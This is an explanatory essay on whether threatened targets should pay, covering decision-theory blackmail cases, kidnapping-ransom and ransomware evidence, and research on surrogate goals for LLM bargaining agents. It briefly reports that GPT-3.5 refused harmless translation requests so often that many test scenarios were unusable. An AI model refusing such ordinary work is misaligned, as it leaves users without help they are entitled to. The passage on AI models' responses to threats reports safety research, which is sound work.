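Decision theorists disagree about whether a target who has failed to deter a threat should pay, even when they agree on the facts. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and her target. She has written a program that, once started, sends the target a blackmail letter and then publishes the information unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are always right.

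The blackmailer has good reason to be careful, because she gains $1,000 from each target who pays and loses $1,000,000 on each one who refuses. She makes money only if more than about 99.9% of her targets pay.

*Functional Decision Theory* adapts the case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, in which an AI that trades shares is threatened with a virus that would crash the market. The AI can pay $100 million to stop the virus. If it refuses, it and the researcher who wrote the virus will each lose at least $150 million. In both versions, refusing triggers the harm automatically, so the target cannot hope that the threatener will back down.

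### Three theories and one letter

Yudkowsky and Soares compare three people who receive the letter. Eve follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. Carl follows causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends the act with the best causal effects. Fiona follows functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a replacement for both. She chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it.

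Eve pays. She already has the letter, so she would expect to lose $1,000,000 if she learned that she had refused, and $1,000 if she learned that she had paid. Carl also pays, because the program is running and his payment would stop it.

Fiona refuses. Her decision procedure is whatever turns her beliefs and goals into a choice, and the blackmailer has an accurate model of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the procedure and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both add 6,288 and 1,048, both show 7,336, although neither affects the other. It would make little sense to imagine one showing a different answer while the other stayed the same, so Fiona doesn't imagine herself refusing while the blackmailer still predicts payment. If her procedure leads her to pay when she gets a letter, the blackmailer foresees this and she loses $1,000. If it leads her to refuse,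 the blackmailer foresees that too and never runs the program, so she loses nothing.

In slightly simplified notation, each person chooses the act *a* with the highest expected value:

EDT: E(value | act = *a*, letter received)

CDT: E(value | do(act = *a*), letter received)

FDT: E(value | do(response to a letter = *a*))

The vertical bar means "given that". The term "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting something to a chosen value and changing only what depends on it. Eve and Carl both take the letter as given. Fiona treats it as an input to her procedure, so her calculation includes situations in which no letter arrives. She thinks the prediction and her choice both depend on how she reasons, not that refusing sends a signal into the past.

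Before any threat was made, Eve, Carl and Fiona would all have wanted to be committed to refusing, because the blackmailer would then have left them alone. Eve and Carl would gladly have paid for a way to bind themselves. They disagree with Fiona only about what to do if they have no such commitment.

### Blackmailers who make mistakes

If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, Fiona never gets a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. A policy of paying costs $1,000, since payers always get the letter. A policy of refusing costs $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000), so Fiona refuses even after getting a letter that the blackmailer sent by mistake.

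Paying and refusing cost the same at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that paying is better. The paper says that Fiona pays if the error rate is 0.011%, but this must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100, which fits the argument.

The same arithmetic limits how much a blackmailer can charge. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens one refuser in a hundred, a policy of refusing costs $10,000 on average, so Fiona does better to pay any demand below that. If the blackmailer runs the program against everyone without predicting anything, a known refuser is in as much danger as a known complier. Fiona then compares $1,000 with $1,000,000 and pays, as Carl does. If a threat would arrive whatever the target's policy, the target should therefore respond to it as they would to a hazard.

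How the blackmailer makes her predictions also matters. If all she knows about a particular dentist is that dentists usually pay, he will get the letter even if he has privately resolved to refuse. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses this difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box holding $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected you to take it alone. According to the paper, FDT applies most clearly when the predictor simulates your thinking. If the predictor only sorts people into categories, its predictions depend on what other people did in the past. FDT could still recommend taking only the closed box if imagining that you chose differently meant imagining that those people did too, but the paper calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical". Unless we accept that hypothetical, the dentist's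 resolution doesn't protect him, and he should pay.

### The termite letter

Eve and Carl both pay in mechanical blackmail, but they respond differently in another case from the same paper. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A predictor known for his honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and works out how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse. The letter explains this rule. Decision theorists call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both".

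Eve pays because, given that she has the letter, paying means the house is sound and refusing means it has termites, and losing $1,000 is much better news than losing $1,000,000. Carl refuses because paying would have no effect on whether the house has termites. Fiona also refuses, because her response to the letter helps determine whether she gets one but not whether the house has termites.

Suppose the chance of termites is 1%, which makes the expected damage $10,000 whatever the owner does. An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever the house is sound, which adds 0.99 × $1,000, or $990, to her average loss. An owner who would refuse gets the letter only when she has termites, and it costs her nothing. In the original and more extreme version, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the share-trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and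 a researcher sends the same kind of letter asking for $100 million. An AI that would refuse loses $600,000 on average, compared with $100.2 million for one that would pay.

The letter contains no threat, despite the name. The predictor did not bring the termites and does not offer to remove them, so they are a hazard. For an owner who would refuse to pay, the letter is a completely reliable warning of termites, and she should call an exterminator. An owner who would pay is spending $1,000 to learn that her house has no termites, and an inspector might have charged less to tell her that. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* cites David Lewis's complaint that EDT leads to "an irrational policy of managing the news".

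Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Eve would pay even if she knew herself perfectly, because the rule for sending the letter connects the termites to her payment and not to some hidden inclination of hers. Defenders of EDT therefore can't rely here on their frequent reply to such complaints, that people who know their own inclinations learn nothing more from what they choose.

Carl and Fiona make the same choice for different reasons. Suppose they have termites and someone asks what would have happened had they paid. Carl says that he would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, which would mean the predictor was wrong, although by assumption he never is. Fiona says that the predictor would have foreseen her payment and sent no letter. This difference doesn't change what they do about the termites, but it is why they choose differently in mechanical blackmail.

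### A demand for $1

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but can be wrong, so you might face the demand even if you follow FDT. You are also certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage future blackmailers.

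Schwarz thinks that if a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, you should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that could matter to someone who has already been blackmailed, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" and the only choice left is between losing $1 and being ruined.

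*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the comparison is irrelevant because people who follow FDT don't end up in this position. If the blackmailer were perfect, nobody could both receive the demand and refuse it. But Schwarz specified an imperfect blackmailer, so the position is possible, however rare.

In October 2022 a commenter on Schwarz's post gave the better reply that FDT does recommend paying if the blackmailer is fallible enough and the demand small enough. If being ruined is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends paying a $1 demand when the blackmailer is wrong about more than one refuser in a million. At one in 10,000, refusing would cost $100 on average, so FDT and Schwarz both recommend paying. Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on the error rate, but pointed out that FDT still recommends refusing if the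 blackmailer is reliable enough. His objection therefore still holds, but only when the blackmailer predicts far better than any human could.

Suppose she is wrong about only one refuser in ten million, and she deals with ten million people who would pay and ten million who would refuse. The payers lose $1 each, or $10 million in total. On average, one refuser gets the demand by mistake and loses $1,000,000 by refusing to pay $1. The refusers as a group lose a tenth as much as the payers, but that one person would have done far better to pay.

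Schwarz agrees that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average than selfish people who follow CDT, but he doesn't think this shows which choice is rational. He prefers to compare the theories across many decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, and he thinks CDT usually does better on that test. He admits he cannot prove his test is the right one, and that neither side can settle the $1 case from premises the other accepts.

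Another reply, which a reader relayed to Schwarz, is that you cannot be sure you are real when you hold the letter. You may be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction, and your refusal would spare the real person from blackmail. Schwarz answered that he is certain he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The reply has some force if the blackmailer predicts by running a conscious simulation of her target, but none if she predicts only from how nervous the target looks.

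In the blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) presses Schwarz's objection with a case from the philosopher William MacAskill. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions, and you are the last person in the universe. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you should still take the left box, because people who would do so almost always find it empty and save $100.

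That is hard to accept, but the case involves no threat. The predictor made no demand and gained nothing from the $100. Someone could refuse blackmail to make it unprofitable and still see no reason to take the box with the bomb. The case is therefore a stronger objection to FDT as a general theory than to a policy of refusing threats.

### Whether FDT does better

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could punish people for following FDT, just as someone could punish people for following any other theory. They claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where people have accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how they behave in the problem at hand. They also say nobody has yet defined fairness precisely.

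Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* offers a counterexample called "Newcomb's Revenge". The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's Problem, but the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed one only if she thinks you would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should now take both. People who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000, and people who would have taken both get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this less fair than the original. It is less fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, since the payment depends on what you would do in a different problem, but Schwarz would say they designed the definition to suit their theory.

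A reader replied that people often reward others for being trustworthy, while predictors like the one in Newcomb's Revenge are rare. The value of a reputation for refusing threats also depends on which kind of person is more common, and that can't be derived from either decision theory. The reputation is worth having if most threateners want money, but it could be dangerous among people who enjoy hurting anyone who defies them.

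### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

Schwarz also doubts that FDT is clear enough to give advice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision procedure as a mathematical function, so its response to a given letter is as fixed as the sum of two numbers. If Fiona's procedure refuses to pay, she can consider paying only by supposing something mathematically false.

Mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime number by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. If Fiona reasoned from a false supposition in this way, she could conclude that paying would leave her rich, or that it would leave her ruined, because anything follows from a contradiction. Her probabilities would also be inconsistent, because she would be certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear how much else she should suppose is different,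 such as whether a procedure that gave a different response to this letter would also respond differently to a smaller demand or to a kidnapper.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid these questions by assuming that Fiona already has a diagram of what depends on what. They say working out such diagrams from evidence may be the largest open problem for their theory, FDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also says that FDT needs "something like a formal theory of logical causality".

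Bentham's Bulldog argues that nobody could supply one. A blackmailer's model of Fiona will rarely be an exact copy, so we would have to know whether the model's calculation would also have come out differently if hers had, and he thinks there is no fact of the matter. He quotes MacAskill's example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It could be running our calculator's algorithm with different notation, or a different algorithm. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the two calculators count as the same if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. Another said that ordinary causal diagrams rest on similarly uncertain foundations, yet scientists use them successfully.

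The case for refusing mechanical blackmail doesn't need most of this. Schwarz himself asks why Fiona doesn't simply suppose that she is the kind of person who pays, which involves no impossibility. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes FDT as CDT with two changes. FDT chooses a rule instead of a single act, and it follows logical connections as well as physical ones. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the first change alone gives FDT's answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona refuses the blackmailer for the same reason she takes one box in that problem. The main dispute about blackmail is therefore whether to judge a rule or an act, and Schwarz's $1 case addresses that directly.

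### Pride and prior commitment

Schwarz thinks a simpler way to design someone who resists blackmail is to have them follow CDT but care about more than money. A man who would rather see both himself and his blackmailer ruined than submit has a good causal reason to refuse. If blackmailers know this about him, they will leave him alone as reliably as they leave Fiona alone.

*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* objects that Schwarz's answer changes the problem instead of solving it. The original question was what to do if you care only about the losses described, and the post compares his answer to winning at chess by redefining the opening position as a win. Schwarz has replied to similar complaints that real people do care about integrity, reputation and punishing unfair offers. He is surely right about what people care about, and they probably refuse to pay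 more often out of wounded pride than because of decision theory.

But pride will make Carl refuse mechanical blackmail only if he dislikes submitting more than he would dislike losing $999,000. If he dislikes it that much, he will also refuse a blackmailer who threatens everyone, whether or not she expects them to pay, and will lose $1,000,000 where Fiona would have paid $1,000. He could avoid this only if his pride somehow depended on whether the blackmailer had picked him because she expected him to pay.

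A person might also refuse in order to keep an earlier commitment. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a near-perfect predictor who demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret. Making the threat has a small downside for him, so he makes it only when he expects payment. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself in advance to refuse if you can. The post suggests making one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, and keeping it when a case comes up. You would then refuse, as Fiona does, without having to believe that refusing is the rational choice at that moment.

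Schwarz is partly sympathetic to the idea of binding yourself in advance, and accepts for the sake of argument that ideally rational people could do it. But he says they would then be blindly carrying out a plan rather than making a decision, which resembles Lewis's answer to Gauthier about deterrent threats. A commitment also comes too late to prevent the threat if you make it after the blackmailer has predicted your response.

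### Blackmailers who ignore refusals

A blackmailer can make commitments too. Fiona pays if she would be threatened whatever her policy, so a blackmailer who knows this has a reason to stop predicting who will pay and threaten everyone. Fiona could respond by refusing these blackmailers as well, since they adopted their policy only because people like her would give in. The blackmailer could then commit to ignoring that refusal too, and so on without end.

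The following table shows the outcomes in mechanical blackmail if each side adopts a policy and sticks to it.

| | Blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay | Blackmailer threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Target always pays | Target loses $1,000, blackmailer gains $1,000 | Target loses $1,000, blackmailer gains $1,000 |
| Target always refuses | Nobody loses anything | Each loses $1,000,000 |

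Two combinations of policies are stable, meaning neither side would gain by changing alone. In one, the target always refuses and the blackmailer leaves refusers alone. In the other, the blackmailer threatens everyone and the target pays. Each side would like to commit to its policy first and let the other adapt.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study commitments that nobody can revoke and that can depend on what the other side has committed to. Players can make such commitments with smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. In the paper's simplest example, one player has a coin and the other can start a nuclear war that would destroy both players. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin, because nobody would start the war over it. If the other player can commit first to starting the war unless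 he gets the coin, the owner hands it over. But if the owner can commit first to keeping it, the other player has nothing to gain from his threat.

Landis and Schwartzbach also describe the "letters of last resort", in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear attack destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letters call for retaliation. The prime minister must then either order retaliation and bring on a war, or forbid it and leave the country exposed. If Britain had committed first, it could have put the enemy in the same position by promising to attack unless the enemy's orders ruled out retaliation.

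Committing first is generally an advantage in this model. Landis and Schwartzbach specify the order of commitments as part of each game, and note that in practice it depends on the context and may be random. They look for games in which the order makes no difference. Of two schemes they examined for holding a buyer's payment until goods arrive, one has this property. In the other, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive, which costs the buyer a deposit. People who can choose the rules in advance can sometimes remove the advantage of committing first, but a blackmailer's target usually can't choose the rules.

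In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo explains that the order depends on when each side learns about the other, not on the dates of their commitments. Someone who always does what has the best consequences will give way to any commitment they have already learned about, even if the other side made it only yesterday. A blackmailer who has never considered how her target might respond can therefore have an advantage over a target who has thought carefully about her. Both sides then have a reason to commit before finding out more. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a more optimistic post, raises the danger that both might do so. In mechanical blackmail, each would then lose $1,000,000 over a demand for $1,000.

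None of the three theories settles who should give way. Under CDT, each side should commit early if it can and give in if it is too late to commit. Under EDT, Eve should pay once she has the letter, whichever side committed first. Under FDT, the target should refuse if the blackmailer's policy depends on hers and pay if it doesn't, but the theory takes as given whether that dependence exists. When both sides are predicting each other, each can claim that the other should adapt.

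A target who doesn't know which kind of blackmailer she faces can still estimate the odds. With the figures in the table, always refusing costs less than always paying if fewer than one blackmailer in 1,000 would threaten a known refuser and let the program run. Blackmailers also have reason to hope that few of them would do this, because one who threatens everyone loses money if even two targets in 1,000 refuse. If publishing the secret cost the blackmailer nothing, a few refusals would do her little harm, and a target would have much more reason to believe that she makes threats regardless of who would refuse.

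## What happens when targets refuse to pay

If the argument for refusing threats is right, threateners will target known refusers less often. Nobody has tested this in a controlled experiment, but long records of terrorist kidnappings and computer crime provide relevant evidence.

### Hostages

The US and UK governments say they make no concessions to terrorists who hold their citizens, partly because they expect concessions to encourage more kidnapping. For a long time they had little evidence for this. Arin, Feess and Reich wrote in *Negotiating with terrorists* (2011) that people often made a similar claim about terrorist attacks in general, but that no data yet supported it.

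Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared kidnappings of people from three groups of countries: the US and UK, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms, such as France, Germany and Canada. They used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as random events with an average rate and estimates when that rate changed. They estimated that kidnappers' success in winning concessions led to 64% to 87% more later kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period 1978–2013.

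The university press release *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) quotes Sandler as saying that a government that gives in is "essentially trading one for one", since kidnappers will take about one more person for each one it gets back. The release also says that countries that negotiated had up to 87% more kidnappings than countries that did not. But the paper itself, as quoted in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), makes a different claim, that the US and UK avoided an 87% increase in kidnappings of their own citizens by keeping to their no-concessions policy.

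Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking for RAND since the 1970s, also reports how often kidnappers won concessions:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The policies differ less in practice than in official statements. Even after 2001, someone made a concession for about one in ten American hostages.

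Jenkins doubts that the American policy of refusal deters kidnappers. The database he used lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 British, 143 French and 108 German cases. The US and Britain had the clearest policies of refusal and the most citizens kidnapped, though Jenkins notes that more Americans and Britons may simply have been within reach. Kidnappings of Americans also did not clearly fall after the US adopted its policy in 1973. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and at least 118 in the 1990s. With an average of only eight a year, a modest effect would be hard to see.

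These findings are compatible if kidnappings would have risen even more without the policy, as Brandt and his colleagues believe. Sandler himself says that Americans will be the most frequent target whatever their government does.

Kidnappers also often don't know whom they are taking. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Held Hostage* (2015), as Jenkins quotes it, concludes that nationality affects what happens to hostages but does not appear to influence who becomes one. Suppose kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they come across, and the French government pays. The kidnappers then have a reason to seize more foreigners of every nationality. Researchers who follow French hostages over time will correctly find that ransoms lead to more kidnappings, and those who compare nationalities will correctly find that Americans are no safer than anyone else. Refusal can help travellers as a group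 in this situation, but it gives Americans no special protection.

Secret and private payments weaken the policy further. In the 1980s the US secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon, and American families and companies have often paid ransoms themselves. A kidnapper who has heard of the US policy may not believe it, or may expect someone else to pay. Some kidnappers don't want money at all. They may want publicity, a human shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill a hostage and blame a stubborn government, and refusing to pay does not deprive them of these.

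The estimates in Brandt and his colleagues' study could also partly reflect where kidnappers were active. Al Qaeda's kidnappers in former French North Africa found Europeans easier to reach than Americans. Growth in kidnapping there could have led to both more ransoms and more European hostages, even if the ransoms did not cause all of that growth.

Jenkins finds better evidence that paying encourages kidnappers than that refusing deters them. In 1969 Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. The next year it released 40 for the German ambassador and agreed to an exchange for the Swiss ambassador that eventually freed 70. In Argentina, the government's refusal to deal led guerrillas to kidnap executives of companies that would pay, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins thinks catching kidnappers and breaking up their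 organisations did more to reduce kidnapping than any policy on concessions.

Refusing also puts the hostages in more danger. *Held Hostage* found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. Suppose there are 100 kidnappings under a policy of refusal, and that conceding would lead to 87% more. Refusal would then lead to 47 deaths, while conceding would lead to 187 kidnappings but, at the 12% death rate, only about 22 deaths.

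This calculation probably makes refusal look worse than it is, because jihadists' hostility to the US explains some of the difference in killings. If conceding had cut the American death rate only to 30%, 56 hostages would have died and refusal would have been better. The calculation also omits the people terrorists kill with weapons bought with ransom money. But New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* confirms that the difference is large, reporting that 41 of the 90 Western hostages murdered by their captors between 2001 and 2016 were American.

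### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. Attacks are much more common than political kidnappings, so there is more evidence about what happens when victims refuse. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that only 28% of victims paid in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, reported in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that the share of its clients who paid fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026. The share then rose slightly, but nearly 80% of cases still ended without payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

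Other counts give very different results. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* reports figures from the security firm S-RM, and SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports figures from Proofpoint, another security firm. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) covers Ransomnews's analysis of victims whose decisions became public.

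| Who counted | Which victims | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its clients, July–September 2026 | A little over 20% |
| Chainalysis | Victims in 2025 | 28% |
| S-RM | Cases it handled in 2025 | 24%, up from 14% in 2024 |
| Proofpoint | Extorted organisations worldwide, published in 2026 | 54% |
| Ransomnews | Victims whose decision became public, January–August 2026 | Just under 9% |

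Victims who refuse to pay have less reason to keep quiet about it, which probably explains why the Ransomnews figure is so low. A decline in payment is likely but not certain, because S-RM's figure rose while Coveware's and Chainalysis's fell.

Gangs meanwhile claimed more victims than ever. The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (Infosecurity Magazine, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, 2026). Check Point counted 2,830, also a record (Help Net Security, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, 2026).

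Attack counts depend partly on how many victims refuse to pay, so a rising count does not by itself show that refusal is failing. Gangs usually name victims on public "leak sites" to put pressure on them, and a victim who pays quickly may never appear there. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organisations a year and name only those that refuse. If 600 pay, the gangs name 400. If 280 pay, they name 720, so the count is 80% higher even though the number of attacks is the same. Gangs also exaggerate, and victims had confirmed only 247 of Comparitech's 2,627 attacks.

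However, this cannot explain most of the latest rise. Coveware found that 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*, and the share was only slightly lower a year later. The share who refused therefore grew from 77% to about 80%, far too little to account for a 61% increase in claims.

A likelier explanation is that attacks have become cheaper. Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026) reports that basic access to a hacked company network cost about $1,427 in early 2023 and less than $500 by the third quarter of 2026. LeMagIT's *Rançongiciel : comment les défenses progressent malgré la hausse des attaques (études)* puts the median payment in 2025 at nearly $59,000. A gang that spends $500 on access to each victim recovers that cost if one victim in 118 pays. Gangs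 have other expenses, but they can clearly make money even if four victims out of five refuse.

Many gangs also now steal data without locking it, which takes less work. Researchers at Nord Security think this is a major reason for the rise (*Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). They also think that police action against major gangs held attacks down in 2025 and that the market has since recovered. Infosecurity Magazine's article on Comparitech's count suggests that AI may be another cause, because it lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

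Refusal seems to have made each attack less rewarding. Chainalysis found that total payments fell by 8% in 2025 while claimed attacks rose by 50%, so gangs earned about 39% less per claimed victim. That should discourage some attackers, but others may attack more organisations to make up the loss. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if victims had kept paying at the old rate.

The figures are even weaker evidence on whether refusing protects a particular organisation. In 2026 the Berlin state government refused a demand for about $2.3 million, and the gang published more than 5 terabytes of its data. The Swiss train maker Stadler Rail refused to pay $12.3 million and also had data published. Once a gang has the files, publishing them takes little effort and shows other victims that it carries out its threats.

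Many victims probably refuse because paying gets them so little, not because they want to deter anyone. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. Proofpoint found that 22% of British organisations that paid faced another extortion attempt. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang to delete stolen data, but the gang later began naming the company's clients to get ransoms from them too.

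### Banning payment

A government can make refusal more credible by outlawing payment. On 3 December 2026 the UK government announced plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, from paying ransomware demands. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* argues that criminals will have less reason to attack organisations that cannot pay. Under the ban, a hospital manager would also not have to convince a gang that she would refuse.

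The ban is not yet law. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* says the government will put it in a National Security Bill but has given no timetable. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* says other companies could still pay, though medium and large ones would have to report attacks within 72 hours. In the US, North Carolina already bans its public bodies from paying.

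Critics expect gangs to turn to organisations outside the ban, much as Argentina's guerrillas turned to companies. Such a shift would make the ban's effect hard to measure. Suppose gangs attack 100 covered and 100 uncovered organisations a year, and after the ban they attack 80 and 120. Covered organisations now suffer a third fewer attacks than uncovered ones, but the total hasn't changed. Researchers would have to count attacks on both groups together to see whether the ban had deterred any attacks or only changed the victims.

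Earlier bans on kidnapping ransoms are not encouraging. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia tried them for a while, with little apparent effect. Families could still pay in secret, and few people would want to prosecute them. A public hospital would find it harder to hide a payment, but a ban could leave it without working systems for weeks.

### Backups

An organisation can make refusal cheaper by keeping backups of its data that an attacker cannot reach. Suppose a company faces a demand for $400,000, the median payment among Coveware's clients in the third quarter of 2026. Without backups, refusing would cost it $2 million, so paying would save it $1.6 million. If backups cut the loss to $300,000, refusing would cost $100,000 less than paying.

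Keeping backups is an ordinary precaution, even against a threat. Backups reduce the harm from refusing to pay and give the attacker nothing, whereas a ransom funds the next attack. They also protect against fires and broken disks, so a company doesn't need to know whether a hazard or a criminal will destroy its files. If enough companies keep backups, ransomware gangs will earn less, although a gang that can't tell which companies have them may still attack.

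In S-RM's cases, 88% of ransomware victims had backups of some kind, but 30% of those with fully usable backups paid anyway. Attackers had stolen data in 80% of cases, and a backup does not stop them from publishing it. Backups have thus weakened the threat to lock files and given gangs a reason to rely on the threat to publish them. Deleting sensitive records that a company no longer needs would help against both threats.

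### Threats to burn money

Backups limit the harm when a threatener acts on a threat. Some AI researchers want to remove that harm by giving an AI agent a "surrogate goal", an extra goal that threateners can target without hurting anyone the agent works for. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told the agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money, so she can threaten to do that instead with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

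Unlike a policy of refusal, a surrogate goal is not meant to reduce the number of threats or the chance that they succeed. Alice is no worse off, so she has no reason to resist it, but she has to believe that the agent really cares about burnt money. If the agent treats both threats alike, she also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat to burn money. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats that would hurt him.

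Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat normal and surrogate threats alike. Each of their 101 scenarios included a normal threat, a surrogate threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. The researchers generally sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

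They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained a model further on examples of the desired answers.
- A three-step method had the model detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the normal threat and then answer the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model did not know that the original threat was harmless when it answered.
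- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the models' responses to normal threats most closely, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The three-step method was less successful with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Bob would not want his agent to campaign against artists who burn banknotes, so the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when models could reason in writing first and by more than 10 when they could not. Fine-tuning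 changed it by about 9 points.

In preliminary experiments, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats (threats to do something harmless) as frequently as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few pointless threats in their training text. If a character in a story threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves, the listener probably has some reason to mind. Before they could test surrogate goals, the researchers had to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats. A model that gives in to such threats would be easy to exploit, because anyone could make them with almost no effort.

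The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently. The experiments also tested only how models respond to threats, not whether real threateners would believe in a surrogate goal or switch to burning money.

### When both sides can gain

A surrogate goal is a "safe Pareto improvement", an arrangement that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, however the original conflict would have turned out. The two sides can therefore accept it without agreeing on who would have won. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study a version in which the players make symbolic moves and have committed in advance to turn each result into real actions and payments.

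One of their examples is a form of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to swerve but both suffer if neither does. In this version, a player can also concede completely, which gives the other player 8 and the conceder 0. Without an agreement, nobody would concede, because swerving is always better for them than conceding. But the players can agree that one of them will concede and that they will divide the 8.

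| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
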